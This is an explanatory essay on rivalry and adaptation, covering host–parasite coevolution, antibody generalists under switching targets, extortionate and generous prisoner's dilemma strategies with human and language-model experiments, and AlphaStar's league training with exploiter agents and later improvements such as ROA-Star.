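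Anything that changes the burden of defence, or the number of enemies, can move a population between fluctuating selection and an arms race. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, found less fluctuating selection when nutrients were plentiful. More food can make resistance less of a burden and allow denser populations, in which bacteria and phages meet more often. Gómez, Ashby and Buckling (2015), in *Population mixing promotes arms race host–parasite coevolution*, grew bacteria and phages in soil and found fluctuating selection, but mixing the soil turned it into an arms race. They think mixing exposes bacteria to more phages, which makes broad resistance more valuable.

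This may help to explain why laboratory and field results differ, because laboratory flasks are often well mixed and rich in food. On horse chestnut leaves, phages were most infectious to bacteria from the recent past and less so to those from four months earlier, as expected under fluctuating selection.

### Water fleas from old mud

Water fleas of the genus *Daphnia* produce resting eggs that sink into pond mud, where spores of their parasites also survive. Decaestecker and colleagues (2007), in *Host–parasite 'Red Queen' dynamics archived in pond sediment*, revived both from successive layers and exposed the water fleas to parasites from earlier, the same and later times. Parasites from the same layer as their hosts were generally the most infectious.

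The result fits fluctuating selection rather than an arms race, which would have given later parasites the advantage over earlier hosts. The parasites seem to have adapted to the common types of water flea within a few years, then lost that advantage as those types declined. Each layer mixes several seasons, which can hide a short delay between a change in the hosts and the parasites' response.

The parasites' infectivity cycled over the years with little lasting increase, but their virulence, the harm an infection does, rose steadily. A biologist who measured only infection rates would have missed the rise in virulence.

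### How quickly the target changes

In the laboratory, phages evolved to infect a broader range of bacteria when the bacteria they faced changed, but change can be too fast or too slow to produce generalists. Sachdeva, Husain and colleagues (2019), in *Tuning environmental timescales to evolve and maintain generalists*, studied this with a model of the immune system. During an infection, the cells that make antibodies mutate and compete, and the cells whose antibodies bind best to the virus multiply. Most of these antibodies recognise only some variants of a virus like HIV, but a few recognise many because they bind to parts that hardly change.

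In the simplest version of the model, an antibody has 19 sites and binds its target if at least 15 of them match. The two targets share 12 sites and differ at the other seven. Only about 1.3% of the antibodies that can bind a given target can bind both. Generalists and specialists are equally fit on a target they can bind. Specialists win because they are much more numerous and because random mutations are more likely to turn a generalist into a specialist than the reverse.

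Sachdeva and colleagues started with ten identical specialists, in an environment that could support up to 500 antibody-making cells, and switched the target back and forth. In units of the average time between one cell's chances to divide or die, they illustrate three speeds:

| Time between switches | Typical result |
|---|---|
| 1 | The population dies out before it finds a generalist |
| 60 | Generalists evolve and persist |
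| 400 | Generalists evolve, then drift back into specialists |

To be useful, the time between switches of the target must be longer than the population takes to find a generalist and shorter than it takes to lose one. Both limits are proportional to 1/μ, where μ is the mutation rate, so if a population mutates twice as fast, the target has to switch about twice as fast to have the same effect. In small populations with many possible antibodies, finding a generalist can take longer than losing one, and then no fixed switching speed works reliably.

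Changing the speed of the switches can solve this problem. The researchers start with slow switches, which give the population time to evolve generalists, and shorten each interval to five-sixths of the previous one. An interval of 60 would be followed by 50, then about 42, then about 35. By the time the switches are fast enough to kill specialists, the population contains generalists that can survive them. In the simulations, this schedule did better than any constant speed.

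In a second version of the model, mutations that would make an antibody worse separate specialists from generalists. If the target switches very fast, the population effectively faces the average of the two targets and gets stuck, because any small change makes it less fit. At a moderate speed, each switch drives specialists away from the state they had just reached, and some happen to become generalists. These stay generalists because they do about equally well against both targets. Very slow switching mostly wastes time, because only a switch makes specialists start evolving again.

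How well the method works also depends on how different the targets are. When Sachdeva and colleagues built the model from antibody sequences of an HIV patient, alternating two viral targets produced generalists, while presenting both at once did not. They then shuffled the data to raise a measure of similarity between specialists for the two targets from 0.43 to 0.78. Alternation became less effective, because switching targets hardly disturbs the population when the specialists are too similar. This is a simulation based on real sequences, so it doesn't show that a vaccine schedule designed this way would work in people.

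Older theory seems to conflict with these results. According to *Evolving generalists in switching rugged landscapes*, earlier models found that slow change favours populations that switch between specialists, while rapid change favours a single generalist. Those models identify which strategy does best once both are available, whereas Sachdeva and colleagues study whether a population of specialists can evolve into generalists before it dies out or gets stuck. Very rapid change can make a generalist the best strategy and also prevent it from evolving.

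Experiments with changing temperature give the idea some support. *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment* describes 24 populations of *E. coli* that evolved under fast, slow or random changes, and reports that the regular changes favoured generalists, so regularity may matter as well as speed. But temperature doesn't respond to the bacteria's adaptations as a living enemy would.

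Sachdeva and colleagues point out that coevolution can by itself make an enemy change at a suitable speed. Bacteria gain little from a new defence while the old one still keeps phages out. Once phages overcome the old defence, a better-defended mutant spreads, and the phages face a new target just after adapting to the last one. A rival whose pace doesn't depend on its opponent's progress, such as one adapting mainly to somebody else, may change long before that opponent catches up.

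## Extortion strategies that win every match and lose the population

Phages and bacteria gain only at each other's expense. Other rivals can also gain together, and then a strategy that outscores every opponent may still do badly. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. These are the usual payoffs, with the row player's first:

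| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so two players who meet once and care only about their own score will both defect and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's earlier moves. Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate indefinitely, while a player who always defects gets 5 against tit-for-tat only in the first round.

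### A rule that ties two scores together

A player can also demand more than an equal share. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, described strategies that remember only the previous round but fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the opponent does. They called these zero-determinant strategies, after the algebra in their proof. Some of them set the opponent's score at a chosen value between 1 and 3. Extortionate ones enforce

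my average − 1 = χ × (your average − 1)

where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and χ is a number above 1. With χ = 3, the extortioner's surplus over 1 is always three times the opponent's.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a simpler proof that needs no determinants. After each round, the extortioner works out

(my payoff − 1) − 3 × (your payoff − 1)

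and divides the result by a constant, here 26. It adds this to 1 if it has just cooperated, or to 0 if it has just defected, to get its probability of cooperating next:

| Last round (extortioner / opponent) | Payoffs | Result | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 3, 3 | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 ≈ 85% |
| Cooperate / defect | 0, 5 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 50% |
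| Defect / cooperate | 5, 0 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 ≈ 27% |
| Defect / defect | 1, 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0% |

Each result is therefore 26 times the expected change in the extortioner's cooperation from one round to the next. Over a long game, these changes add up to the difference between the first round and the last, which can't be more than 1. The average change per round shrinks to zero, and so does the average result, which gives the extortion rule. The argument holds for any opponent strategy, so an opponent can't escape the rule by using a longer memory or switching rapidly.

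Against an unconditional cooperator, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. It scores 3 points in each of those rounds and 5 in each of the other 4, an average of 41/11, or 3.73, per round. The cooperator scores 3 in each of the same 7 rounds and 0 in the other 4, averaging 21/11, or 1.91.

An opponent who considers only its own score still does best to cooperate. If it cooperates at random half the time, it averages 1.52 and the extortioner averages 2.56. Full cooperation raises its average by 0.39 and the extortioner's by 1.16. Press and Dyson simulated an opponent that kept taking small steps towards a higher score, and in every run it ended up cooperating fully. They advise an extortioner who faces such an opponent to keep her strategy fixed and stop thinking about the game.

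The opponent gains by adapting, since it gets 1.91 a round instead of the 1 it would get by always defecting, but most of the benefit goes to the extortioner. An opponent who thinks the extortioner might relent can refuse to cooperate, which lowers its own payoff by 0.91 a round and the extortioner's by 2.73. This pressure has no effect on an extortioner that has fixed its strategy and stopped responding to what the opponent does.

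### Meeting your own kind

Two extortioners can't both have three times the other's surplus unless both surpluses are zero, so they get 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each.

A lone extortioner in a population of unconditional cooperators gets 3.73 a round to their 3, so extortion spreads. As it does, extortioners meet one another more often. If x is their share of the population, the two types do equally well when

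x + 3.73 × (1 − x) = 1.91x + 3 × (1 − x)

which happens at x = 4/9. Everybody then averages about 2.5, including the extortioners, who would all have got 3 if the population had stayed cooperative. Higher multiples make this worse:

| Multiple (χ) | Extortioner against cooperator | Cooperator's score | Extortioners' final share | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 29% | 2.79 |
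| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 44% | 2.52 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 62% | 2.13 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 78% | 1.68 |

A greedier extortioner also displaces a milder one, because both score 1 against any extortioner but the greedier one scores more against cooperators. Each increase in greed benefits the player who makes it but lowers the population's average score, much as a stronger toxin can spread within a strain of bacteria and shrink the strain.

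Unconditional cooperators are unusually easy victims, however. Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after 0 or 1. An extortioner with a multiple of 3 gets these long-run averages:

| Opponent | Extortioner's score | Opponent's score | Score when two such opponents meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.73 | 1.91 | 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.36 | 1.45 | 3 |
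| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An extortioner never loses a match. But to spread from rarity in a large population, it must score more against the residents than they score against each other, and it does this only against unconditional cooperators. Win-stay, lose-shift displaces extortioners even though it scores almost a point a round less than they do when they meet. A lone win-stay, lose-shift player among extortioners gets 1.45 points a round, while the extortioners get 1 against each other. Once win-stay, lose-shift is common, its players get 3 against each other, while an extortioner gets only 2.36 against them.

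In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) found the same pattern with a strategy that fixes its opponent's score at 2. It beats win-stay, lose-shift by 2.45 to 2, but scores only 2 against itself. In their simulations of 1,024 players, it died out even when it started with 60% of the population. The score-fixer could narrowly displace another strategy they tested, a cooperative one, but when strategies could mutate, a population of score-fixers evolved into that cooperative type. Most mutants of a score-fixer no longer fix the opponent's score, and score-fixers generally do badly against defecting strategies that don't fix scores.

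A score-fixer that recognised its own kind could cooperate with them and exploit everyone else. Adami and Hintze calculate that such a strategy would displace unconditional defectors if it started with more than 20% of the population. If the defectors also learned to recognise and cooperate with one another, the score-fixer would need to start with more than 69%. Rivals could also imitate the recognition signal, which would start an arms race.

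### Strategies that lose and spread

Generous strategies reverse the extortion rule by measuring from 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation, instead of 1:

3 − my average = m × (3 − your average)

With m above 1, a generous player falls further short of 3 than its opponent does, so it never wins a match. With m = 1.5, it scores 0.86 against an unconditional defector's 1.57, and 1.29 against the extortioner's 1.86. But two generous players get 3 each. In a population of extortioners who get 1 from each other, a lone generous player gets 1.29 and spreads. Defectors are harder to displace because a lone generous player gets slightly less than they do, but generous players outscore defectors once they make up more than 1/11 of the population.

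Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out how much generosity a population can afford. They call a strategy robust if no mutant has a better chance of taking over than 1/N, the chance it would have by luck alone in a population of N. When payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction and the population is large, selection favours a mutant's takeover only if

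(mutant v. mutant) + 2 × (mutant v. resident) > (resident v. mutant) + 2 × (resident v. resident)

where each term is the first player's score. Generous residents get 3 from each other, and mutants can't average more than 3 among themselves. A mutant can therefore succeed only if the resident falls short of 3 by more than twice as much as the mutant does. A generous strategy with m below 2 never lets this happen. The exact limit is (2N − 1)/(N + 1), which is 1.97 for 100 players, 1.73 for ten and 1 for two, where no generosity is safe.

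Stewart and Plotkin also simulated populations that could adopt any strategy with a one-round memory. All but the very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as chance would predict. Generosity didn't always win, because the best strategy also depended on the mutation rate and the available rivals. Even so, this is a clear case of a generalist outlasting a specialist. An extortioner excels against opponents that yield, while a generous player does acceptably against almost everyone and very well against its own kind.

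### Cycles of cooperation and defection

Cooperative populations can still return to defection. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak found in 2005 that a finite population with rare mutations can cycle from unconditional defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation and back to defection.

The payoffs explain each step. Among defectors, tit-for-tat loses almost nothing in a long game, and it gets 3 whenever it meets its own kind. Once everyone plays tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperators also get 3, so they can become common by chance. If a share a of the population cooperates unconditionally and the rest plays tit-for-tat, a defector averages

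5a + 1 × (1 − a) = 1 + 4a

which is more than 3 when a is above one half. The population is easy to exploit by then because its members have stopped retaliating, which they had no need to do while everyone cooperated. The yeast that lost its immunity to a toxin nobody was making became vulnerable in a similar way.

Extortioners can help a population escape from defection. In a population of defectors, they score the same as everyone else, so they can become common by chance. Unlike defectors, they also reward cooperation. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, extortioners, like tit-for-tat, acted as a stepping stone from unconditional defection to win-stay, lose-shift, which then displaced them.

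Win-stay, lose-shift doesn't always end the cycle. It switches back to cooperating after every mutual defection, so with the usual payoffs an unconditional defector gets 5 and 1 from it in turn. That averages 3, the same as two win-stay, lose-shift players get from each other. Hilbe and colleagues mostly studied a version in which cooperating costs the player c and gives the partner b. In that version, win-stay, lose-shift reliably resists newcomers if b is more than twice c.

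### Small populations

Extortion is a good strategy in a population of two, where only outscoring the one rival matters. In a group of three, a lone extortioner still leads, averaging 2.36 against two win-stay, lose-shift players, who average 2.23 because each plays half its matches against the extortioner. In a group of four, the win-stay, lose-shift players average 2.48 and overtake the extortioner. Hilbe and colleagues let populations adopt any strategy with a one-round memory and found that extortion lost its advantage above about ten players, for the payoffs they used.

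If success means finishing ahead of rivals, a firm with one competitor is therefore in a very different position from a firm with fifty.

### When it pays to adapt more slowly

Extortion can also succeed in large populations if extortioners never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues modelled this with hosts and the microbes living inside them. Each side plays only against the other, so a host that extorts its microbes is never extorted by other hosts.

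Adapting quickly is then a disadvantage. Once extortion has made the microbes cooperate, a host could raise its payoff from 3.73 to 5 a round by defecting. But if hosts switch to defection, the microbes soon stop cooperating. In the simulations, neither side could extort the other when both evolved at similar speeds. When the microbes evolved much faster, they gained at first, but the hosts later extorted them and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. *Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations* (Frean and Abraham, 2003) had also found that a slowly evolving species can "enslave" a fast one.

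These are examples of the Red King effect, which Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King Effect*, proposed for species that benefit each other. Suppose each partner can be selfish or generous. A selfish partner gets 2 from a generous one, who gets 1. Two selfish partners get nothing, and two generous ones get k each. If a share y of the other species is selfish, being selfish pays better when

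2 × (1 − y) > k × (1 − y) + y

With k = 1.5, being selfish pays only if fewer than a third of the other species' members are selfish. If half of each species starts out selfish, generosity pays better for both. The faster species becomes generous first, and the slower one can then profit from being selfish. With k = 0.5, the threshold is 60%, so from the same starting point selfishness pays at first for both species. The faster one becomes selfish first, and the slower one then has to be generous.

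The starting mix therefore decides which species gains. The Max Planck Society's *Evolving slower gets you the bigger piece of the pie* (2003) explains why the slower species may often gain in nature. Each species grows best where it is selfish and its partner is generous. Most individuals of each species may come from such places, so selfish individuals from the two species will often meet. The article compares the effect to bargaining with one's hands tied.

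Later work narrows the claim. In *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) added rare mutations that occasionally switch the two species from one arrangement to the other. This reversed the long-run outcomes, so the species under weaker selection did better when k was low and worse when it was high. Generation time and mutation rate made no long-run difference. In *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, Gokhale and Traulsen (2013) found that faster evolution can still be an advantage when many individuals interact at once. Evolving slowly helps only if the rival's best response to it also benefits the slower side. When one side's gain is the other's loss, as between hosts and parasites, Veller and colleagues found that evolving faster helps.

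### People who face extortioners

A player who maximizes its own score gives in to extortion, but people often don't. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a computer program, without telling them what kind of opponent they had. The program used one of four strategies:

| Program | Program's average per round |
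|---|---|
| Strong extortion | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | €0.237 |

The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents and the generous ones fell behind theirs, as the theory predicts. But the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones, because people cooperated with them in 68% of rounds, compared with 34% for the extortionate programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortion refused to cooperate at all. When a student cooperated 10% less against strong extortion, the student lost about €0.011 a round and the program lost €0.029.

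Hilbe and colleagues think a wish for fairness explains much of this, and more than half the students said equality had influenced them. The programs' opening moves may also have mattered. The generous programs always started by cooperating, while the extortionate ones started by defecting and never cooperated after a mutual defection. People were almost four times as likely to cooperate when the program had just cooperated, so a bad start may have discouraged them. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) disputes the result and suggests that 60 rounds gave the students too little time to learn. Cooperation with the extortionate programs did rise from 30% in the first ten rounds to 40% in the last ten, but the rise could easily be due to chance.

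People extort most successfully when they have a visible reputation or more power. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) used a related game in which only one side can gain by extortion. The simplest way to extort in this game is to cooperate in, say, 75% of rounds, often enough that the partner still gains by cooperating. Partners changed every round. When they could see how often a player had cooperated in the past, 10 of 29 players averaged more than full cooperation would have earned them. When partners saw only the player's last move, none of 27 did. A partner can't tell from a single defection whether the player usually cooperates.

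In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, players in a stronger position earned 27.1 cents if they extorted their partners and 22.1 if they didn't, while the extorted partners earned 16.1. Without such an advantage, extortion seems to need an added reward to be profitable. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that players who behaved like extortioners outscored their partners but earned less than generous players, until the experimenters added a €10 bonus.

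### Tournaments

Researchers have also looked for a strategy that does well against many different opponents. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper ran 195 strategies through thousands of computer tournaments and found none that did well in every kind (*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, 2024). Knight, Harper and colleagues trained strategies to take over populations or to resist takeover (*Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, 2018). The best invaders came from training that maximized total payoff. The best resisters had evolved a handshake, a sequence of opening moves by which they recognized their own kind. Adami and Hintze had suggested that extortioners would need to recognize their own kind too.

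A strategy may be able to win matches and also keep a population. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes one called CAPRI, which bases each move on the last three rounds. It belongs to a tiny group of "friendly rivals" that cooperate with their own kind and never let an opponent outscore them in the long run. The paper argues that these strategies resist replacement in populations of any size.

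*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested language models against classic strategies in such tournaments, with the usual payoffs. The models' wins and their lead in points both grew as the games got longer, and the instructions in the prompt strongly affected how they played. More wins don't necessarily mean that a model's strategy would spread, since extortioners win matches too.

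*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) added selection between rounds of the tournament and varied the chance that a game would end after each move. Against an opponent who punishes one defection by defecting for the rest of the game, cooperation is worthwhile with the usual payoffs only if that chance is at most 50%. The paper used 10%, 25% and, as a stress test, 75%. At 75%, games last 1.3 moves on average, which leaves almost no time for retaliation or extortion to work.

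Mistakes also affect how well a strategy scores. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) tested strategies that models wrote when told to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and in some matches each move had a 10% chance of being reversed. At that error rate, two tit-for-tat players average only 2.25 points a round, because they keep retaliating for accidents. Two win-stay, lose-shift players average 2.60, because they usually return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection.

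## AlphaStar's league of main agents and exploiters

Tournaments between fixed strategies show which entrant does best, but training a strong player also requires choosing its practice opponents. The simplest choice is self-play, in which a program practises against its current self, so its opponent is always as strong as it is. Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go, though the Go programs still lose to some weak opponents.

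StarCraft II is harder to learn this way. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only the map near their own units. Many of the game's strategies form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained its StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, in a league of opponents, some of which served only to expose its weaknesses.

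### Why self-play can go round in circles

In self-play, the learner repeatedly finds a change that beats its current version, and the changed version becomes the next opponent. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that these steps are sure to add up to progress only in a transitive game, where beating the latest version means beating all the earlier ones too. In such games, self-play helps by making the opponent stronger as the learner improves, because a learner that wins almost every game gets little information about which changes help.

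Balduzzi and colleagues also prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Their disc game has only the cyclic part. Each strategy is a point in a disc, here with a radius of 1, and the strategy v = (v₁, v₂) scores

v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

against w = (w₁, w₂). Every point except the centre beats one half of the disc and loses to the other half. Three points spaced evenly round the edge form a game of rock-paper-scissors. A learner that always switches to the best response to its current version goes through these points:

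| Version | Position | Score against the previous version | Score against version 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | – | 0 |
| 2 | (0, −1) | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |

Each version beats the previous one by the largest possible margin, but the fourth loses to the first, and the fifth is identical to the first.

Smaller steps don't help. The direction of improvement is always at right angles to the line from the centre, so the learner circles and drifts outwards, as cautious learners do in rock-paper-scissors. The drift makes it easier to exploit, because a strategy at distance d from the centre loses d points to its best counter. Self-play moves the learner away from the strategy at the centre, which ties with every other strategy.

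### Practising against the past

Fictitious self-play replaces the current version as the opponent with an equal mixture of all previous versions. In two-player zero-sum games, that mixture converges to an equilibrium. In the disc game, the best response to a mixture lies on the edge, at right angles to the mixture's average position. If each version's position is drawn as an arrow from the centre, each new arrow therefore has length 1 and is at right angles to the sum of the previous ones. By Pythagoras' theorem, the sum of n arrows has length √n, so their average is 1/√n from the centre. After 100 versions, the best counter to the mixture wins only 0.1 points.

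However, each individual version still lies on the edge, where its best counter wins a full point. Fictitious self-play therefore produces a robust collection, but someone who has to pick a single version from it gains nothing from that robustness. AlphaStar could partly avoid this problem because a single network could vary its strategy from game to game.

*GARIP* (2026) compares plain self-play with fictitious play in Kuhn poker, a version of poker with a three-card deck. The average strategy from plain self-play had an exploitability of 0.373, while fictitious play with exact best responses had 0.043.

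StarCraft games are expensive to simulate, and an equal mixture wastes many of them on old versions that the learner beats almost every time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore introduced prioritized fictitious self-play. If x is the learner's win rate against an old version, the chance of facing that version is proportional to a weight f(x). AlphaStar normally used

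f(x) = (1 − x)^p

where a larger p concentrates practice more heavily on the hardest opponents. For main exploiters, and for main agents that were struggling, it used

f(x) = x(1 − x)

which favours opponents of about the learner's own strength. With three old versions and p = 2, the learner would divide its games like this:

| Win rate against the old version | Equal mixture | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
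|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 0.3% | 11% |
| 70% | 33% | 12% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 87% | 38% |

Practising against the hardest opponents also changes the learner's objective. Suppose it beats 99 old versions easily and always loses to the hundredth. If it played each equally often, learning to beat the hundredth would gain it one win per 100 games. If that also made it lose an extra 2% of its games against each of the others, it would lose about two wins, so a learner that maximizes its average win rate would not fix the weakness. Weighting opponents by (1 − x)^p pushes it to fix the weakness.

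Balduzzi and colleagues proposed roughly the opposite method, which trains each of the best agents against the ones it already beats or ties with, so that each develops its strengths. In the disc game this pushes agents outwards, while training against opponents that beat them pulls them towards the safe centre. The outer agents win more from weak opponents, so a population of them is better at exploiting mistakes. In Colonel Blotto, where two players divide ten coins among three areas and the larger stake wins each area, this method produced stronger populations than self-play or fictitious play. The method suits a designer who can field a team of specialists, but AlphaStar had to play each race with one network.

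### Twelve agents with three jobs

A StarCraft player chooses one of three races, called Terran, Protoss and Zerg, which have different units. The league had 12 agents in training. All of them started as networks that had learned to imitate human games, and they regularly added frozen copies of themselves to the league as "players". The agents differed mainly in whom they practised against:

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
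|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3, one per race | 3, one per race | 6, two per race |
| Opponents | Current main agents (35% of games), all frozen players (50%), and past main exploiters or players it has forgotten how to beat (15%) | Current main agents, with some games against older versions if it wins under 20% | All frozen players |
| When it adds a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating all frozen players in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
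| Reset to the imitation network | Never | After every copy | After 25% of copies |

A main exploiter can succeed with a single trick, such as an early attack that the main agents can't counter. Its training doesn't penalize it for losing to other players. After adding a copy of itself to the league, it is reset to human-like play and may then find a different trick, so it has little time to become a well-rounded player. League exploiters need a strategy that works against many players, but main exploiters don't train against league exploiters, whose weaknesses can therefore go unnoticed. The main agents face all these tricks and are never reset, so they can keep what they learn.

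DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares the exploiters to a player's friends, who practise particular strategies to help that player improve rather than to beat everybody. Narrow self-optimization is useful here because the exploiter's later defeats don't matter, unlike those of bacteria and firms that specialize.

The exploiters were brittle. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 cycles involved at least one exploiter, and only about 200 involved main agents alone. Part of this gap exists because many more trios included an exploiter. If a quarter of the league's 900 players were main agents, they would form about 1.9 million of its 121 million trios. About 0.01% of those trios would be cycles, compared with 2.5% of the trios that include an exploiter, which is still a more than two hundredfold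 difference.

Training took 44 days and produced almost 900 players. Each of the 12 agents used 32 of Google's AI chips and had 16,000 games running at once.

### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the design in a smaller setup, with one map, only Protoss players and 10 billion training steps. They rated the resulting agents against a fixed set of opponents on the Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. They also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training:

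| Practice opponents | Elo | Worst result against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture of past versions | 1143 | 69% |
| Prioritized mixture of past versions | 1273 | 70% |
| Current self only | 1519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half prioritized mixture | 1540 | 71% |

On average, the plain self-play agent lost more than half its games to at least one of its own predecessors, even though its rating was only 21 points below the mixed method's, which is close to an even match. Its 46% win rate in those matchups is still far better than a learner would achieve in the disc game, so the agent makes a lot of progress through self-play in StarCraft but loses some of it along the way.

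Practising only against past versions of itself prevented most of the forgetting but left the agent much weaker after the same amount of training. The mixed method avoided this trade-off. Half of its games were against past versions, which was enough to preserve old skills, and the other half were against an opponent that improved as quickly as the learner.

Adding exploiters helped even more:

| League | Main agents' Elo | Relative population performance |
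|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

The main agents from the full league were rated 284 points higher than those trained without exploiters, and would be expected to win at least two in three games against them. However, about a third of the test opponents were early league exploiters, which may have favoured agents that had practised against exploiters.

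Relative population performance is one league's win rate against another when each uses the mixture of its players that does best against an opponent doing the same. Suppose the opposing league can play rock, paper and scissors, and a tie counts as half a win. A league that can play only rock scores 0%. One with rock and paper can guarantee 33% by playing paper two-thirds of the time, and one with all three scores 50%. A league improves on this measure by adding strategies it lacked, even if its best player is no stronger.

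The league could only learn to counter strategies that one of its agents discovered, and most of the starting variety came from human games. Without any human data, the Elo rating fell from 1540 to 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. Human data affected the rating far more than the exploiters did.

AlphaStar was limited to about 22 actions every five seconds to keep it comparable with people. Doubling that limit lowered its rating from 1540 to 1411. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agent may have learned more about controlling its units precisely and less about different strategies.

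### Did the league stop cycling?

At each point in training, Vinyals and colleagues calculated which mixture of existing players was hardest to exploit. Most of the weight went to recent players, whereas old players would have kept returning to the mixture if the league had been cycling through the same strategies. For example, player 40 entered the mixture when it joined the league on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer players had completely overtaken it. Recent main agents also consistently beat older ones.

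That calculation includes only strategies present in the league, so the researchers trained 17 separate opponents to follow particular human strategies. The main agents beat a growing share of these opponents. This is better evidence of robustness, because the main agents had never practised against those opponents.

The main exploiters did worse as training went on, which the researchers took as another sign that the main agents were becoming robust. It could equally mean that the exploiters had become too weak to find the main agents' remaining flaws, and later work supports this explanation.

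In anonymous games on StarCraft's official server, the final AlphaStar reached the top league with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active human players. But the server matched it with opponents who didn't know they were facing AlphaStar, so they had little chance to study it. The researchers stopped an earlier round after 50 games because AlphaStar's anonymity had been compromised. They acknowledge that the online games did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

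Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who had lost to an earlier version of AlphaStar, said he could still spot some weaknesses. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) found examples in the published recordings of the online games, where top-league players had easily beaten AlphaStar with uncommon strategies. One was the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds defensive cannons near the opponent's base early in the game. DeepMind had included a cannon rush among the strategies it used to choose its 17 test opponents. Passing a test against a program that used a strategy evidently didn't guarantee that AlphaStar could withstand the same strategy from a skilled person.

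### Stronger exploiters

A league needs exploiters that can keep up with the main agents. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to rebuild AlphaStar's league with much less computing power. Fully training the exploiters would have taken more than ten days per training period. With less training, they could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the gap widened over time.

Huang and colleagues at Tencent found that exploiters in their reconstruction of AlphaStar also lost their effectiveness late in training. They think a strong main agent has so few weaknesses that an exploiter searching freely is unlikely to find one. Their system, ROA-Star, keeps exploiters that search freely but adds two kinds that concentrate on particular openings. The first starts from the latest main agent and refines one of its best openings, looking for mistakes in how the main agent controls its units. The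 second starts from human-like play and practises openings that the main agent rarely carries out properly, looking for gaps in the main agent's strategy.

ROA-Star also learns to predict what the opponent is building out of sight, and rewards an agent for scouting that improves the prediction. This addresses a weakness that training against past players may leave, since knowing how to counter a cannon rush doesn't help an agent much if it notices the cannons too late.

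After five days of training, the main agent's lowest win rate against any main agent in the comparison was 6% for the rebuilt AlphaStar. The new exploiters raised it to 21%, opponent prediction alone raised it to 19%, and the two together raised it to 50%. After ten days, Huang and colleagues tested the main agents against every player from both leagues:

| | Rebuilt AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
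| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Worst win rate | 1% | 44% |

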